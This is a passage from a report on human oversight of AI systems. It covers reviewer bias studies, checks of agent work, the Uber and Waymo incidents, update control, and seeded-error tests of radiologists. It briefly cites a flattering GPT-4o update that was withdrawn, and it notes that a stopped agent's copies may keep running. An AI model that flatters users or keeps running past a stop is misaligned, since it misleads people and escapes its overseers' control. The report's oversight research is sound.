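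Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion, meaning excessive reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Their reluctance did not protect against discrimination, because they could not tell which advice to reject and ignored fair and unfair advice alike.

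Recruiters had a better effect in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, software listed 100 candidates, and recruiters could use the list or go straight to their own search. The table gives women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 would be parity:

| Method | Ratio |
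|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the list improved on it, both with the candidates they picked from it (a ratio of 0.791) and with those they found afterwards (0.876).

The recruiters decided which vacancies to use the list for, so the comparison was not randomised. For the vacancies where they used it, the top of the AI list was already slightly fairer, at 0.710, which may explain part of the difference. The study also has no data on who got the job.

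Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, told them to contact 15 to 25 people for each vacancy, and let them search its whole CV database. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw each applicant's gender and nationality and could only choose between two people. Jobindex's recruiters had more power to change the outcome and less opportunity to act on their own prejudices, which may explain the better result, although neither study tested this.

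### Checking the work of agents

An agent's reviewer has to check a long series of actions as well as the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, a web-browsing agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Among participants whose agent had guessed, only half noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

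The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is weak because each format was used with different tasks. Still, participants' comments suggest that they did worse with the flowchart because a reasonable-looking process often led them to accept a wrong answer.

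The third study linked such a checklist to the full record of the agent's actions and compared this interface with the standard one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new interface made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Participants who found an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

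*Looks Fine to Me* traced where checking breaks down. Its 36 participants wrote short programs with a coding agent. In two of six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, 26 of them through these stages:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
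| Checked a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to review its own code, accounted for the largest share of missed defects. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but misread it. Participants generally had little sense that they had failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

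### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A reviewer who rarely works without the system may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, from four Polish colonoscopy centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced an AI polyp detector. In these 1,443 colonoscopies, performed by 19 experienced doctors, the share that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have become less vigilant, but a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

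A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detector. The figures are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
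| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before. The trial weakens the case for rapid skill loss but does not rule it out, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Neither study covers what happens after years of use, or to people who have never learned to work without AI.

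### Forming an independent judgement

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the system's output can compare that output with their own judgment. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly countered their tendency to follow the system's answer, although they liked the system less. In the invented hospital, the software could hide the detector's answer until the radiologist had recorded her own, then ask her to look again if the two differed. A scan's place at the front of the queue would reveal that the detector had flagged it, so the hospital would have to mix flagged scans with others that doctors had marked urgent.

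Independent review is valuable when people and the system make different mistakes. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the AI services flagged all 12 bleeds that radiologists missed, and radiologists found all 45 that the services missed. A second human reviewer can catch some of the same errors that AI would. In Stockholm, Järlevi and colleagues found that the AI systems flagged 24 bleeds the first radiologist had missed, but the second radiologist had found 16 of these without AI.

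Reviewers also need evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. One program in *Looks Fine to Me* was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. For the follow-up agent, such evidence would come from the original radiology report and the booking system.

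Reviewers must have easy access to the evidence they need to check an AI system's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check.

### Uncertainty and explanations

Showing reviewers the system's confidence had no significant effect on the combined performance of people and AI in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A more promising method is to give the reviewer a short list of possible answers, built so that it contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has a single entry, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this improved accuracy on certain tasks. The method suits a choice among 20 diagnoses better than a bleeding detector, which has only two possible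 answers, so a list of two rules nothing out for the radiologist.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. They had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. That finding comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them may account for it. It also measures improvement over people working alone, which does not establish that explanations help people reject wrong outputs. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the fact only approximate how a model reached its answer and may increase trust without improving judgement. The higher confidence in wrong answers that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured is consistent with that warning.

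An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something the reviewer can verify. For example, a radiologist can check a marked spot for a suspected bleed in seconds, but a paragraph explaining why the scan is probably clear gives her little to check.

### Training, time and practice

People who practise on a system's actual errors can get better at recognising them later, according to research that Sterz and colleagues cite. The hospital's practice cases could include bleeds just under the brain's outer membrane, which commercial detectors often miss.

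General AI courses may not be enough to enable reviewers to catch errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training before receiving advice from a language model. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without these errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

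Feedback looks more promising. After participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three programs had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the gain. A single obvious failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it is a reason to spread training cases over the year.

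Specialist knowledge also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The cases were written descriptions, so the result may not apply to reading images.

Time limits have to allow for the system's mistakes. One study in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that a false alert added 74 seconds to a radiologist's median reading time and a missed bleed added 65. At those rates, the hypothetical detector's errors would take up nearly 11 hours a month. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though the extra work created by finding a defect may explain part of the difference. Neither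 study tested a workload limit, so each hospital has to find out how quickly its reviewers can work before they miss more errors.

Regular practice without the system is a simple precaution against skill loss, though neither colonoscopy study tested it. Radiologists could spend one session a month reading scans with the detector's answers hidden until they had finished each report. These sessions would also give the hospital a record of their unaided performance, so it could notice a decline.

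### Authority to disagree

Reviewers may recognise an error and still let it pass. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals, who put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. The sample is small, but the problem could plausibly arise wherever an override costs the employer money or slows the work.

Accountability can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may hold back if they think they couldn't explain it well. The hospital could instead ask radiologists for a brief reason in a sample of all cases, whether or not they agreed with the detector. Sánchez likewise recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the system's advice, and that the reason not be simply that the system gave it.

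Such a record may also protect staff. Sánchez explains that clinicians may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, or for ignoring available information if they reject correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has reportedly received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

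Ben Green, a policy researcher, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that laws should not rely on reviewers in this way. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require, so requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets the organisations that built or bought them shift the blame to front-line staff. Green would instead make institutions justify using a system at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it, before they put it into service. Sterz and colleagues, like other critics, find it ironic that organisations often adopt AI to overcome human failings and then appoint the same fallible humans to supervise it.

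Defenders of oversight can answer that the failures have causes an employer can change. Sterz and colleagues cite cases of operators catching a machine's errors, and a growing understanding of what helps them do so. Their four conditions also limit who deserves blame, since people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to change it, enough knowledge, and control over their own actions. If a radiologist overlooks an unflagged bleed at the end of a double shift, much of the moral responsibility may lie with whoever set the rota, though Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ.

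The Joint Research Centre draws a conclusion close to Green's from its own experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for moving from reliance on individual reviewers to a system that also includes technical safeguards, organisational rules and continuous monitoring of outcomes. It does not propose removing the reviewers. Removing them would not make a discriminatory system fair, and the Danish recruiters improved on the software's list.

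Green's demand for evidence is the most persuasive part of the objection, and a hospital can meet it without abandoning review. It can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among its radiologists' cases to measure how many they catch, and check how often they overturn correct outputs. If they catch 70% of errors but overturn more than 3.9% of correct outputs, the hospital needs to show that the errors they prevent are worse than the ones they add. Otherwise, it should change the review before presenting it to patients or regulators as a safeguard.

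## Overriding, stopping and updating a system

A radiologist who overrides a detector's wrong flag helps one patient. If the same error keeps returning, somebody has to restrict the detector, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. The hospital should decide in advance who may do this, because the fault may appear at night.

### Interventions from small to large

The invented hospital's scheme might look like this:

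| Intervention | Trigger | Who may order it | How fast | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | A radiologist disagrees with the detector | The radiologist reading the scan | Before the report goes out | The scan, both answers and the software version |
| Exclude a group of cases | Errors cluster on one scanner or type of patient | Safety officer; the governance committee confirms | Within an hour | The errors, the limits of the exclusion and its start time |
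| Raise the level of review | More than 70 missed bleeds in a month, cause unknown | Clinical lead | Same day | Extra scans read and errors found |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors rise after an update | Clinical lead, with the IT team | Within a day | Both versions' answers on the same scans |
| Stop | Serious harm, or a fault with no known limits | Clinical lead, or the senior radiologist on duty | Within minutes | Time, reason and the state of the queue |

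The hospital doesn't have to work through these in order. Suppose the detector starts missing half the bleeds on the older scanner, which images 50 of the 500 bleeds each month. If the hospital stops using the detector on that scanner only, it keeps about 405 correct flags a month from the other scanners, all of which it would lose in a full stop.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, used an exclusion in spring 2026 while it had no fix for a flooding problem. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Outsiders can sometimes order an exclusion too. Under California rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can direct a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

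Returning to an earlier version helps only if the update caused the fault, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. If a new scanner caused the fault, the earlier version will probably fail too.

Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. In the invented hospital, one radiologist can stop the detector at night, but the governance committee should approve restarting it. An unnecessary stop adds a few hours of work, provided the fallback can handle the workload.

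### Why a stop button is not enough

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button, but a person has to notice the danger in time to press it. On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat could have taken over by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board:

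| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system places her in the car's path and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
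| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

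At 44 miles per hour, the hardest braking the system allowed would have stopped the car in about 92 feet. That left nearly four seconds after the first detection for somebody to notice and react. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

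Eight days later, Arizona's governor ordered Uber to suspend its tests. Uber later made the Volvo's safety systems available during self-driving and allowed its own system to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. It also installed a camera that triggers a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds.

A handover to a person works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

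Gaube and colleagues stress that the person taking over must be aware enough of the situation to do so safely. The invented hospital allows more time for this. Suppose an update makes the detector flag almost every scan, and the radiologist on duty takes 30 minutes to notice, 20 to confirm the fault and 10 to restore the ordinary queue. About 14 scans arrive in that hour, and on average fewer than one shows bleeding. An hour may be tolerable here, but a car in traffic has to protect people without waiting for a handover.

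### Safe states for different systems

A stopped system can still do harm, so its designers have to work out what condition it should stop in:

| System | Harm from an abrupt stop | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle | It blocks a freeway lane | Stationary, out of the traffic, with its hazard lights on |
| Hospital alert | Staff take a missing flag to mean a clear scan | No flags, the ordinary queue, and "not analysed" on every screen |
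| Agent changing an appointment | The patient loses the old appointment and has no new one | Both steps complete or both undone, with a list of unfinished work for staff |

Arizona's rules for driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, give "bringing the vehicle to a complete stop" as an example of a reasonably safe state. However, stopping is less safe in the middle lane of a freeway than on a quiet street.

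The hospital's follow-up agent should book the new appointment before cancelling the old one. If it is interrupted between the two steps, the patient has two appointments, which staff can easily correct. The agent should send the letter last, because nobody can take it back. To stop the agent, the hospital has to withdraw its access to the booking system as well as close the program, since another copy may still be running.

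### A fallback with enough staff

In the basic version of the example, the fallback is cheap. Radiologists read every scan anyway, so stopping the detector changes only the order. The trouble starts if the hospital has cut its reading to 1,500 scans a month, as in the earlier review budget. All 10,000 scans then return to unaided reading, at three minutes each:

| | Scans a day | Hours of reading a day |
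|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 333 | 16.7 |
| Within the radiologists' capacity | 50 | 2.5 |
| Shortfall | 283 | 14.2 |

If a radiologist can read for six hours in a shift, the hospital needs two or three more radiologists every day. Without them, a three-day stop leaves 850 scans unread. If the unread scans were typical, about 42 would show bleeding, though reading the most urgent scans first should reduce that number. Reading every scan in the usual 2.5 hours would allow 27 seconds for each.

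Switching the detector back on does not clear the backlog, because the radiologists' ordinary work already fills their time. They would need about 42 more hours to catch up.

The hospital therefore has to arrange the extra capacity in advance, perhaps through a call-in rota or a contract with an outside reading service. It should also limit how long the fallback can run. If it can find only half the missing hours, the backlog still grows by about 140 scans a day, and within days the hospital may have to send patients elsewhere. The original business case should include the cost of this standby capacity, since it reduces the savings from reading fewer scans.

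The replacements must also be able to do the work. Radiologists who seldom read scans without the detector may have lost some skill, and an outside service may not know the hospital's systems. To test for both problems, the hospital could run drills in which it switches the detector off for a shift, with extra readers on hand. It could record how soon everyone knows the detector is off, how many scans the radiologists read an hour and whether the outside readers can log in. At least one drill should take place at night, when fewer people are available.

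### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

In 2026, Waymo and California's regulator both used exclusions to take the company's driverless taxis off freeways while leaving them on city streets. The account of events up to June is Waymo's own, as given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, which a software update can remedy.

| Date | Who acted | Action |
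|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Waymo | Restricts freeway driving after six incidents in which cars passed closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 May | Waymo | Restricts it again after seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo | Installs new software, and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 11 November | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
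| By 17 November | Waymo | Pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo | Files two recalls |

Waymo traced the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. However, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

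The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof that the cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

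The DMV's order covered only California, but Waymo extended the pause to all five areas where it had offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Extending the pause was sensible, because a fault in shared software can affect cars in other states too. Waymo continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so it could still collect evidence for a repair.

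One recall covers closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy at the end of November, so the ban on driverless freeway trips was serving as a temporary remedy for all 4,488 vehicles. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. Waymo completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, before filing the recall.

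Waymo defends itself by citing its overall record, which Potter gives as 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A ban could conceivably cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers go back to human drivers. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in the rare situation where road workers are standing behind the cones. The DMV's narrow restriction is a reasonable response because it left the city service running.

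The incidents came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day near San Francisco. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so correcting them one by one is too slow. Clustering also makes the counts hard to interpret, because a month with few incidents may have had few closures. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, outsiders cannot tell how much the June update helped.

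### Repairing a fault and releasing the new version

To repair the system, engineers first find the cause of the error. They run the stored scans through the faulty version, changing one thing at a time, such as the image format or a setting, until the error disappears. They can do this only if the hospital has kept the scans and version numbers.

They then retest the repaired version on the cases that failed and on the original test set. Suppose it finds 30 of the 40 bleeds that the old version missed on images from a new scanner. Both versions find 347 of the 385 bleeds in the original test set, so their sensitivity there is the same. But the new version might miss 12 bleeds that the old one found, while finding 12 others that the old one missed. A specialist should review the 12 newly missed bleeds, because they may all be of one dangerous type.

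The retest should also include variations on the original failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that all affected cars had received software to prevent them from driving off before a school bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an update from late 2025 had failed to prevent cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. One possible explanation is that Waymo had tested too few variations.

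After the retest, the hospital can release the new version in stages. It first runs silently alongside the old version on every scan, which provides about 500 bleeds a month for comparison without affecting patients. It then goes live on one scanner. A single scanner images too few bleeds to reveal a small loss of sensitivity, but this stage can expose a major fault or a problem in how staff use the flags. When *n* cases pass without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so after 1,000 scans with no missing answers, the true rate of missing answers is probably below 0.3%.

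The old version should stay ready for use throughout. Once the new one is on every scanner, the hospital watches it more closely for a few months, using a CUSUM chart with a head start.

### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining on recent data can repair one weakness and create others. Suppose the hospital group's provider retrains the detector mainly on scans from type C machines, where it performed worst:

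| Scanner type | Share of bleeds | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in misses per 1,000 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 92% | 89% | +15 |
| B | 30% | 88% | 85% | +9 |
| C | 20% | 75% | 88% | −26 |
| All | 100% | 87.4% | 87.6% | −2 |

Average performance barely changes, but the detector now performs worse for four-fifths of patients. Mixing old scans into the new training data can reduce this loss.

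Retraining can also reinforce a system's mistakes. If the hospital reads only flagged scans, the scans with the 50 bleeds that the detector misses each month are recorded as clear. A new version trained on those records learns to classify similar scans as clear.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. If a broken feed has changed the image scale, a retrained detector may adapt to the wrong scale and fail when someone repairs the feed. The provider should therefore find the cause before retraining, and should use only labels that the detector has not influenced.

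### Approving a class of updates in advance

US rules for medical devices can slow repairs. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a change after release generally requires another submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for AI software. Under these plans, a provider describes future updates in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

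The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. For the invented detector, they might contain:

| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on images from new CT scanners, for the same patients and use |
| Method for making and testing them | A new test with at least 385 bleeds, a pass mark for each scanner type, and release in stages |
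| Assessment of their impact | The risk of missing more bleeds on older scanners, and the conditions for returning to the old version |

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new submission. Using the detector on children, or leaving scans it marks as negative unread, would probably need one because the intended use would change.

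The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that research on plans from 2023 to 2025 found most manufacturers of AI devices were not using them, and called this a "missed opportunity". Other countries may follow the FDA, since an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA (2026) is seeking comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

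A plan can shorten the wait for a repair, but the regulator no longer examines each update before it reaches patients, so the plan's tests have to be strict enough to reject a bad update. The plan covers only changes the provider foresaw, so it helps little with an unexpected fault. The hospital still needs notice of every update, because its baseline describes the old version.

### Reporting incidents and using the reports

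Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the death in Tempe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one case the operator had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. A regulator who had known about the earlier incidents might not have foreseen the fatal crash, but could have asked how much the cars depended on an alert operator.

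The invented hospital should likewise collect near misses, such as a bleed that the detector missed and a radiologist caught. A short report could give the scan, the software version, the detector's output, what the staff did and what happened to the patient. One named person should read each report within a day and decide whether it has to go to the provider or the authorities. That person should also tell whoever sent the report what happened next, because staff may stop reporting if they never hear back.

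A confirmed incident should lead to a change in the requirements, the tests or both. Suppose the detector missed a bleed because a new scanner produced unusually thin slices. The hospital could limit the intended use to the slice thicknesses it has tested, reject other images automatically and add thin-slice scans to the next acceptance test.

Incident cases belong in a separate test set. If the hospital added 40 bleeds that the detector had missed to the 385 in the original test set, measured sensitivity would drop from 90% (347 of 385) to 82% (347 of 425), although the detector had not changed. The hospital should also withhold some of these cases from the provider so that they cannot leak into the training data.

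## Testing whether human oversight works

A hospital can appoint reviewers, train them and give them a way to stop the detector without knowing whether they catch its errors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which no certificate or job description can show. To tell whether oversight works, an assessor has to find out what people do when the system is wrong.

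### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an assessor confirms that a stop button exists and that reviewers have learned about automation bias. This is quick, and a missing stop button is a serious finding, but reviewers who approve everything could still pass. In an experiment, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the errors they detect and correctly override. This gives direct evidence, but it takes expertise to run, and the result may not hold after a software update or a change of staff.

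Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment if the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. Setting the pass marks before the test makes such a defence harder.

Organisations can also use a checklist to see whether they have tested human oversight. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It recommends regularly inserting artificial anomalies, recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and testing operators without the system.

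For the invented hospital, the options might compare like this, at three minutes a scan:

| Method | What it can establish | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Reviewers, training and a stop control exist | One day for an auditor |
| Rereading past cases | How often reviewers were right to accept or override an output | 20 hours for 400 scans |
| Seeded errors in live work | How many known errors reviewers catch | 5 hours for 100 scans, plus preparation |
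| Controlled comparison | Whether people and the detector together do better than either alone | 240 hours for six radiologists to read 400 scans twice |

### Running a seeded-error trial

1. **Define the errors that matter.** The hospital cares most about bleeds that the detector fails to flag, so it collects past examples and grades them by how hard they are to see.
2. **Choose a realistic rate.** Normally about one unflagged scan in 180 shows bleeding. Ten seeded scans a month raise this to one in 150, while 100 would raise it to one in 60.
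3. **Add clean cases.** Some of the inserted scans should be clear and correctly unflagged, so that the hospital can also count wrongful overrides.
4. **Keep the test from taking effect.** The scans carry test identities, and the software holds back their reports. Somebody outside the clinical team keeps the list and checks that nothing reaches a real patient's record.
5. **Record the result and the time taken.** *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) separates four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or refers an unclear case to someone else.

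The fourth step matters because a test that changes the live system becomes an incident, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems, but a hospital could use the same design to test people. The researchers made four copies of each scientific paper. They left one unchanged to measure false alarms and spread 12 errors of varying severity across the other three, so that no copy contained implausibly many errors.

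The source of the seeded errors also affects the result. The hospital could take bleeds that the detector had found and simply remove the flags, but these may be easier to see than the bleeds it really misses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for detecting this kind of problem in software development, where one system checks another's work. Applied to the hospital, it would be

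radiologists' miss rate on the detector's own misses / their miss rate on bleeds from elsewhere

If radiologists miss 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that radiologists and the detector have trouble with the same scans. A trial that used only the easier bleeds would overstate the protection radiologists provide.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

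If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 60% to 78%. The hospital could reasonably conclude that the reviewers catch more than half of errors, but not that they catch at least 65%.

Showing that reviewers rarely miss anything takes a different calculation. If their true miss rate were 5%, they would catch *n* errors in a row with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, the hospital needs

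*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

So 59 seeded errors with no misses show a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The test is harsh on good reviewers, since one unlucky miss fails it. A larger test can allow a miss or two while offering the same assurance:

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

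At ten seeded scans a month, the smallest of these tests takes six months and the largest more than a year.

The calculations assume that each seeded error is missed independently and with the same probability, but reviewers differ. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on facial recognition research in which people varied widely in their ability to tell faces apart. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people checking a coding agent's work, beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven members.

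The hospital should therefore look at each reviewer's results as well as the team's, but treat individual results with caution. If ten radiologists split 100 seeded errors evenly and one of them catches seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for that radiologist's detection rate runs from 40% to 89%.

### Why frequent seeding makes reviewers more alert

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews baggage-screening research in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, they looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there.

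Seeding partly reverses this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, which raised the overall share to 25%, helped participants find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common and helped mainly with targets that looked like the seeded ones.

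A letter search is much simpler than reading a head scan, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a hospital that seeded 100 errors in one month would probably measure a better catch rate than its radiologists achieve in an ordinary month. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* has the same limitation. Its researchers inserted 127 errors into reports at a higher density than they found in routine work, and describe the results as "stress-tested detection capability". Withholding feedback from reviewers would probably not remove the effect, because it seems to depend on how common errors appear to be.

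If the hospital keeps seeding errors, the extra alertness becomes part of normal work and is a benefit. The hospital would need to vary the errors, or reviewers might get better at finding only one kind of bleed.

### Comparing people, the system and both together

Seeded errors cannot show whether review improves results overall, because the detector is wrong on every one of them. For that, the hospital needs archived scans on which the detector is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Radiologists read half of them with the detector and half without, then swap some weeks later. Scaled to a month's 500 bleeds, the results might be:

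| | Of the 450 bleeds the detector flags | Of the 50 it misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Radiologists alone | 423 | 35 | 458 |
| Radiologists with the detector | 445 | 20 | 465 |

Radiologists and the detector find the most bleeds together, but radiologists who use the detector find 15 fewer of the bleeds it misses than radiologists working without it. The total doesn't show this, so the hospital should report the two columns separately. It should also count how many clear scans each arrangement reports as bleeds.

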